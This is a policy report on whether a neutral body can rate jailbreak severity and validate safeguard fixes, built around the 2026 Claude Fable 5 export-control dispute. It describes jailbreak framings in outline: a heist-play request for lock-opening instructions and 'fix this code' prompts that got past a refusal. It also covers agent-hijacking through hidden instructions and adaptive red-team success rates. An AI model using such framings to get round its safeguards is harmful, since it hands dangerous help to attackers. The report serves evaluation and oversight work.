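# Whether a neutral consortium can validate fixes and assess risk for AI systems it does not build

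## What it means to validate a fix and to rate a risk

When a flaw is found in an AI system, someone has to rate the risk and validate the fix. Rating the risk means judging how much harm the flaw could enable, and so how fast and how strongly the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) should respond. Validating the fix means testing whether the developer's repair stops the flaw and its variants, and how much it interferes with legitimate use.

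Developers now do most of this work on their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies often grade reported flaws against unpublished rubrics, set repair dates alone and have a reason to grade low. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he knows the practice first-hand but also has a stake in more outside testing. This report considers an alternative, a neutral consortium. Several organisations would form this standing body to judge AI systems it did not build, and no single developer would control its verdicts. The idea became more urgent in June 2026, when a dispute over one reported flaw kept Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

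### One flaw, two questions

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to explain how to open a certain make of electronic lock. A researcher discovers that it will do so if she asks for the explanation as dialogue in a play about a heist. She has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help). One safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The company retrains the classifier on examples of the heist prompt and announces that the flaw is gone. An outsider now has to assess how bad the flaw was and whether the retraining fixed it.

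A jailbreak's severity depends on what it gives an attacker that he could not get elsewhere and on how many kinds of request it works for. An attacker gains little from instructions for picking a lock if locksmiths' manuals and weaker chatbots provide the same ones. Asking for a play about a heist may get a chatbot to explain only one lock, or it may also work for alarms, safes and cars. In the second case it is closer to a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind and concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe severity. The severity scales of 2026 are attempts to provide one.

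How often an attack works is separate from how much harm it would do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce, hid malicious instructions in data that an AI agent would read while handling a user's email and files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, which included sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's largest files for ransom. The theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI's staff warned against dismissing it because its consequences would be much worse.

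### The steps of validation

Before anyone can test a fix, someone must state what it has to stop. This is the first of five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. The developer states the requirement, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind, and only then lists its safeguards and gathers evidence, partly through third parties. Once the requirement is set, the outsider in the lock case has six tasks: reproduce the flaw, retest the exact technique, try variants, let skilled attackers adapt to the fix, count the legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, and test again after later updates.

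Reproducing a flaw takes more than one try, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the verdict from a single try matched the majority verdict from 20 tries on about 92.5% of prompts. With three tries per prompt, agreement rose to 95%. This is one reason Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want a flaw report to state both the steps that produce the bad output and how often it appears. The outsider also needs the old version of the chatbot. The heist prompt's failure on the new version is evidence for the fix only if the same prompt, sent in the same way, still works on the old one, because otherwise the test itself may be broken.

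An outsider can easily replay the reported prompt against the retrained classifier, and if the prompt still works, the fix has failed. If it no longer works, the outsider has learned little, because the company trained the classifier on that very prompt. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) point out in *P2Patch* that automated repair tools often judge a patch by the evidence they used to write it. They had one AI agent patch 101 known software vulnerabilities and another attack the patched programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the original attack. Human programmers make this mistake too. The team describes a 2016 repair to a widely used Java library that stopped the reported attack but left a closely related one possible for more than nine years.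 The 41% figure is specific to software and that pair of agents, so it can't be applied to chatbots, but a chatbot fix can be misjudged in much the same way.

So the outsider asks for the lock instructions as a film script, in French, or in pieces over ten messages. These are variants of one idea, and the outsider also needs to try different kinds of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a classifier cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different family of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time.

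A list of variants is also fixed in advance, while real attackers study the defence they face. A red team does the same, attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the agent-hijacking tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an Anthropic model from October 2024. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks to develop them and others to test them, and the rate rose to 81%. The model is long out of date, but the results show how much a test with old attacks can overstate a system's security. A later public contest, which CAISI helped to analyse in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, drew more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. If enough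 skilled effort defeats every model, a validator cannot sensibly require a fix to be unbreakable, and the useful finding is how much effort it took to break.

A developer could pass everything so far by blocking every request that mentions a play, so someone has to measure how the fix affects playwrights and locksmiths. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Some wrongly blocked requests are therefore expected by design, and the validator's job is to measure how many there now are. Work on patches suggests where to look. *DeepDiff* (2026) compares a program's behaviour on harmless inputs before and after a security patch, and flags any input on which the behaviour differs, even though the crash has gone. For language models, *PatchBench* (2026) starts from prompts that demonstrably produced harmful help and checks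 for damage on similar prompts. The validator has to count wrongly blocked requests on the whole system that customers use. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured its defences one at a time and calculated from the results that together they would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%. The calculation also underestimated the number of successful attacks.

All these results concern one version of one system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them and users change their habits. They want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold. A finding can become misleading even if the system doesn't change. UK AISI, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*,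 includes new external methods for getting round safeguards among the events that matter for the timing of tests.

Validating a fix to an AI model is mostly unlike validating a software patch. In software, a programmer who finds the faulty line can often rewrite it so that a whole class of attacks stops working, and other programmers can read the new line and see why. The final repair to the Java library worked this way. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that vulnerabilities in machine-learning models are harder to pin down because data shapes the models, whereas a programmer's logic shapes software. Retraining a classifier on heist plays moves a statistical boundary, and nobody can read off where it now runs. Longpre and Appel also note that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, which one developer's fix does not repair.

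### What a clean test can support

If a fix fails on a share p of attempts, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, when n trials produce no failure. Three hundred clean trials can therefore show only that the failure rate is under 1% at that confidence level.

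The other formula gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance over k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300. Both formulas use the same underlying calculation. A fix that passes 300 trials may still have a failure rate just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts would very probably get through.

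Existing test sets look too small to catch rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a test would miss the problem in a model that gives harmful output once in a thousand prompts. A well-known set of 313 prompts would miss it 73% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the comparison had 2,100. Even one in a thousand is a high rate for a popular service. Users send language models billions of requests a day, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that rare unsafe outputs are bound to occur at that scale. It proposes steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting the estimate for the steering, which needs far fewer samples. This steering usually requires access to the model's internals.

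Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p stays constant, so they can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been an independent draw at 57%, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have kept failing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore separates near-duplicate, fresh and adaptive attempts, each with its own curve. Adaptive attackers read each refusal, drop what failed and build on what nearly worked, so their hundredth attempt has a better chance than their first. A value of p measured on fixed prompts doesn't describe their chances, and the jump from 11% to 81% suggests how large the error can be.

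The bound also covers only the kind of attempt that the testers made. Results from three hundred heist plays don't show how well the fix handles requests in French. Medicine has long had a rule for this. When a trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked before calculating 3/n.

### Four tests for a validator

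Whether a body can do either job depends on its independence, its access, its expertise and its capacity.

Independence depends on who pays the body, who governs it (above all, who can appoint the assessors or withhold a verdict), and what other business it or its members do with developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Longpre and Appel describe a spectrum from in-house teams (first party) through contracted researchers (second party) to people with no contract at all (third party). In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre remarks that access tends to decrease along this spectrum, so the company's own teams see the most even though they are the least independent.

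*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest scheme for classifying access. It distinguishes black-box access (sending requests and reading answers), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals) and white-box access (a full view, with the ability to retrain the model). It treats information about the model and time to work as separate matters. The black-box tier includes versions of the model without safeguards, but for rating and validation, access to these versions should have its own row. Brundage and colleagues also include staff interviews and governance records.

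| Access | What the assessor can do | Use in the two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read answers, as a customer does | Replay the jailbreak, try variants, count wrongly blocked requests |
| Safeguards switched off | Query the model without its classifiers or refusal training | See what an attacker would gain, which a severity rating needs |
| Internals | Read classifier verdicts and activations, retrain the model | Learn which safeguard stopped a request, find weaknesses that queries miss |
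| Staff and records | Interview employees, read internal test results | Check the developer's account of the flaw and the fix |

An outsider with only the public interface can see that the chatbot refused the heist prompt, but not whether the new classifier blocked it or the model declined by itself. If the model declined by itself, the classifier may be no better than before. Limits on how many requests a customer may send can also prevent the outsider from running 3,000 trials. Deeper access creates another risk, because an assessor who leaks what he learns about a classifier could help attackers get past it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk with on-site work, expiring accounts and controlled interfaces.

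The lock case requires someone who can break classifiers, someone who can work out the statistics, and a locksmith who can say whether the instructions would open the lock. Few organisations employ all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for this situation, and the need to combine these skills is probably the best argument for a consortium over a single auditor. However, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside evaluations, and a consortium would have to recruit from among them.

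Capacity is the ability to do all this fast enough to keep up with releases. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, and that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A fix for a dangerous flaw can hardly wait 20 business days, so a validator may have to give a provisional verdict based on the first few steps and finish the others after the fix is live.

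### Three kinds of body that people call neutral

A body with no developers among its members might include universities, auditors, insurers and civil-society groups, none of which built the system or competes with the company that did. Its weakness is that it tends to depend on developers for money and access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, with the first contribution coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. Pooling the money reduces any one company's influence over its assessor, but it does less to counter interests that all the companies share, such as keeping severity ratings low.

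Developers can also form a body and judge each other. They have the engineers and the computing power, and they know how classifiers fail. But they are also rivals, with a motive to rate a competitor harshly, or to rate it leniently and expect the same in return. A company may also not want to give a competitor access to its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest existing example of such a membership. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside checks "may help to confirm" a developer's safety claims "in appropriate contexts". Such a body can satisfy the rule that no single developer controls the verdict even though developers collectively control every verdict.

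Government agencies such as CAISI and UK AISI often do the work that people want from a consortium, though they are not consortia. The state funds them, and they can hold secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* claimed that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The government has an interest in making that claim, and it is more convincing for a jailbreak that yields weapons advice than for one that yields lock-picking advice. Public funding also doesn't guarantee independence. Longpre classes UK AISI as a second party, alongside the network of red-teamers that OpenAI recruits. A government can also have an interest in an AI company as its customer, its regulator or the promoter of a national industry.

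## The Claude Fable 5 fix and who checked it

CAISI, an agency within the US Department of Commerce, did the outside checking in the dispute that kept Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. It tested Anthropic's safeguards before and after the repair, and the department then allowed the model to return. The public record is thin because Amazon did not publish the report that started the dispute, and the only account of CAISI's conclusion comes from Anthropic.

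### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic rates the model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

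Within two days, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

Officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received an export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so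 it switched both models off for everyone. They were down by 10 p.m., according to The Decoder.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and more than two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick relied on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach hostile users, and on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use and to coordinate future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls (Cyber Security News, 2026).

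### The dispute over severity

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the unpublished paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the patches.

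Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote a proof of concept, which is code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the ability to write such code appeared to be what alarmed the White House (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Attackers can use a proof of concept as a blueprint, but defenders also use it to understand what they have to protect.

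Anthropic argued that the jailbreak deserved a low rating because it offered little capability gain over other available tools. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Moussouris went further, arguing that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, so the researchers had not bypassed anything.

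Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a far more serious claim from officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That would be a large capability gain, but no evidence for it is public, and Stamos said Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could find all the security bugs in something as big as the Linux kernel. Fortune (2026) relays another alarming claim that is just as hard to check, a report by the news site Semafor, from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak.

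The public evidence better supports Anthropic and Moussouris's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but it is weaker evidence of what the technique could do. Fable 5's success at a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do doesn't show how far Fable 5 would go on harder code. Some of the vulnerabilities were in public catalogues, which the models may have seen in training. A neutral assessor could have tried the "fix this code" prompt on difficult, unfamiliar programs and compared the results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a comparison.

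Severity probably did not decide the government's response either. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in answering the first warnings had led to the controls. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything. They say the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

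In the order, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that no interagency review took place. If CAISI assessed Amazon's findings before the order, it had about a day after Jassy's call to do so.

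### What supports the claim that the fix works

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is an odd repair if Anthropic is right about severity, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models it says can find the same vulnerabilities. The fix makes a difference to an attacker only if Fable 5 can do more with the technique than Amazon demonstrated, which Anthropic disputes.

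The previous section listed six tasks for an outsider who validates a fix. Anthropic's announcement of 30 June contains little or no information about most of them.

| Task | What Anthropic disclosed | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | It reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and CAISI tested the old safeguards | How often the technique worked before the fix |
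| Retest the exact technique | The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases | The number of trials and the definition of a case |
| Try variants | Nothing | Results for reworded, translated or split requests |
| Let skilled attackers adapt | Nothing on the new classifier, though researchers can now submit jailbreaks through a reporting programme | Time and effort needed to break it |
| Count wrongly blocked requests | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | The rate before and after |
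| Test again after updates | Nothing specific to this fix | A date or event that triggers a new test |

The figure of over 99% applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", which the classifier was built to catch. Nobody can calculate its margin of error without the number of trials, and even a failure rate just under 1% would not stop a persistent attacker. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is the developer's own judgement of severity, with no examples to check it against. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9% instead, which would mean a failure rate a tenth of the maximum Anthropic's wording allows.

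Tests of variants matter here because the repair is narrow. The classifier recognises a kind of request but leaves the model's abilities unchanged, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, so it offers no protection against techniques that nobody has found yet. If five other companies did find their own ways through, the public has no information on whether the new classifier blocks those methods. Anthropic has other defences, including monitoring for misuse. Before release, outside and internal teams had also spent thousands of hours attacking the original safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that is evidence about the system as it was before the fix.

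There is no published false-alarm rate either. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did. She writes that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that lose Fable 5's help with it will never qualify for Mythos. Her objection affects validation, because whether a blocked "fix this code" request counts as a false alarm or a success depends on whether the request is legitimate or an attack. No test can settle that, because it depends on what the fix is required to stop.

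Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September 2026. Its system card says the new model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, though Anthropic still intends its safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before. If the change covers requests like those in Amazon's report, Anthropic withdrew much of the fix within about two months. That would fit its view that the flaw was minor, and would make CAISI's test of the June classifier out of date.

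### CAISI's verdict and CAISI's position

The public knows CAISI's verdict only through one sentence, in which Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the prior and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This shows that CAISI had both versions to compare, but the sentence does not mention the Amazon technique, the 99% figure or the false alarms. Because the praise also covers the old safeguards, it is unclear whether CAISI thought the fix had improved anything.

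The government has not filled the gap. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not describe the analysis. The most informative account comes from an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic came to Washington to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, replied that its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made further fixes, which agency heads gradually approved. If this account is accurate, outside testers rejected a developer's first fix and got a better one, which is the purpose of validation. However, the official had an interest in making the government look rigorous and did not say what the first fix had failed to stop.

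CAISI's silence may not have been its own choice. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. His letter, Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), asks them to let its research appear as far as possible. By the autumn the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One partial exception is a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and released itself, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. (CAISSI is the centre's new name.)

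AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its leadership has also been unstable. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the administration's first choice as director was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. According to AP, the director hired in April lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, led the centre through the Fable 5 talks and resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

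Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

CAISI is also close to the company whose fix it tested. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary partnership in which both agencies tested its systems at various stages of development. As part of the June settlement, Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside them and a large allocation of computing power. These arrangements improve the evaluators' access and capacity, but also make them more dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic says it trained the new classifier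 while "working closely with the government". If CAISI's staff took part in that work, they later judged a fix they had helped to design.

### Who had a stake in the answer

Anthropic had strong reasons to want a low severity rating and a quick, successful fix, because its newest product was offline and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Amazon's interests are less clear. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and Axios asked in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) why it would harm the company this way. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* describes it as a competitor. Exaggerating a flaw could therefore help Amazon as a competitor but hurt it as an investor. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its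 own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon then helped review the evidence and is now drafting a severity scale with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

Commerce issued the order, negotiated the terms for lifting it and housed CAISI, the agency that tested the fix. If CAISI had found that the flaw was trivial, it would have embarrassed the commerce secretary, to whom it ultimately answers. Earlier in the year, according to Reuters, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. This doesn't prove that CAISI's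 testers skewed their findings, but outsiders can't rule it out without a published method.

Moussouris came closest to being a neutral reader in this episode. She serves on a Commerce advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and a developer that picks its own reader can pick one whose general views it already knows. In June, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

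### Calls for a standing process

Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June, and within days it had 126 signatures, many from heads of security at large companies. The signatories wanted the controls lifted and asked for AI rules that were based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process, enforced fairly and transparently, and no more restrictive than public safety requires. Their support is better evidence of what security professionals need than of how severe the flaw was, since Moussouris said her fellow signatories had not read the paper. SC Media also quotes critics of the letter, including Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order himself but objected that some signatories were now playing down abilities of Mythos that they had earlier presented as a threat.

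Anthropic wanted much the same procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a transparent statutory process governs the decision. Warner called on Congress to create such a process.

The most detailed plan came on 26 June from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. They would base the rating on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it holds up in long conversations and autonomous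 tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or repeat the technique. The government would choose a response to match the rating, ranging from a patch to a full withdrawal of public access. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to compare the state of attack and defence.

Under this process, somebody other than Anthropic would have run the comparison with weaker models before the government chose a remedy. The plan gives much less detail on validating fixes. CNAS lists patching among the possible responses but includes no step for testing the patch. The plan also leaves both risk assessment and validation to agencies of the government that ordered the shutdown.

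### Should government keep the job?

Besides public funding and the ability to keep secrets, government agencies in June had the NSA's specialists and leverage over Anthropic, which a private consortium would find hard to match. Officials say Anthropic maintained that the first round of changes was enough, and it made more because it could not reopen its product otherwise. A consortium with no legal powers would have needed Anthropic's consent to test the model and to delay its return. But the same power let the government act first, and it took a model away from hundreds of millions of people on evidence that Anthropic had by then received only verbally.

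Secrecy is the more lasting problem. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it spread responsibility for testing among security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. Some secrecy about how CAISI attacked the classifier is reasonable, but publishing the number of trials and the rate of false alarms would not help anyone break it. Foreign customers have a further reason to want these figures, because they lost access under an order in which their governments had no say.

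Mingyan Liu's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would separate some of these roles. She objects that the June order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for which models need special handling and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. However, the Department of Defense sponsors them. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, they would be independent of Anthropic and Amazon but hardly of the government, which had already blacklisted Anthropic.

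## Shared scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no common measure of jailbreak severity when they negotiated over Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the Frontier Model Forum released its own framework in November. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and they depend on comparing what the jailbroken model offers with what attackers can already get elsewhere.

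Developers need a way to decide which reported jailbreaks to deal with first, because there can be many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale Anthropic proposed in July has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A scorer finds the level by giving the jailbreak points on four axes and adding them up.

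Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has, such as vulnerability scanners and published attack software. A jailbreak gets the top score, 4, if its misuse would have severe consequences and it either produces work at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up such experts. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who has to pick a few working results out of many useless ones is still supplying the expertise himself.

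Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to expert hackers but score low on ease of weaponisation because only a patient specialist in prompting can make it work.

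Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique gets the highest score if it is already public or so obvious that it might as well be, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a red team would find the technique with standard effort.

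Adding points across the axes makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor, m. A total of s points then stands for m^s, so adding points amounts to multiplying the factors behind them. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". But a score of zero on one axis stands for m^0, which is 1, so it doesn't cancel the other factors. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still collect points for being broad, easy and well known. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that stops the scoring and rates the finding CJS-0 if capability gain is 0.

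Under a second rule, scorers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: an output severe enough to require a response by itself, a flaw that nobody can repair soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with other open flaws. The first reason makes up for a weakness in the sum, because a technique that finds a single devastating vulnerability in widely used software and does nothing else scores 0 for breadth. Anthropic allows other reasons and does not specify who would decide to raise a level.

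The second rule stops a developer from arguing a rating down after the points are assigned. It does much less to stop a developer from scoring capability gain too low in the first place. If the scale is read literally, a score of 0 for capability gain ends the scoring before there is a total to raise.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Most of Anthropic's examples are easy to place. Mitchell mentions a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, which gets CJS-4. A harmless database attack like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0. The more instructive example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging library used by many Java programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

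Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the vulnerability then. The jailbreak therefore gives the attacker a capability he could not have got elsewhere, and Anthropic rates it as more severe. In the third, a present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain is 0 and the level is CJS-0.

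The Frontier Model Forum had already made a similar point in February, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set, it wrote, partly because a capability that counts as advanced today may later become commonplace in defence.

The moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to repair first. Blocking one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another tool, and it takes a useful capability away from defenders. But a moving baseline means a rating is valid only for the date it was given. Ratings will mostly fall as public tools improve, though one could rise if other developers tightened their safeguards and attackers lost their alternatives.

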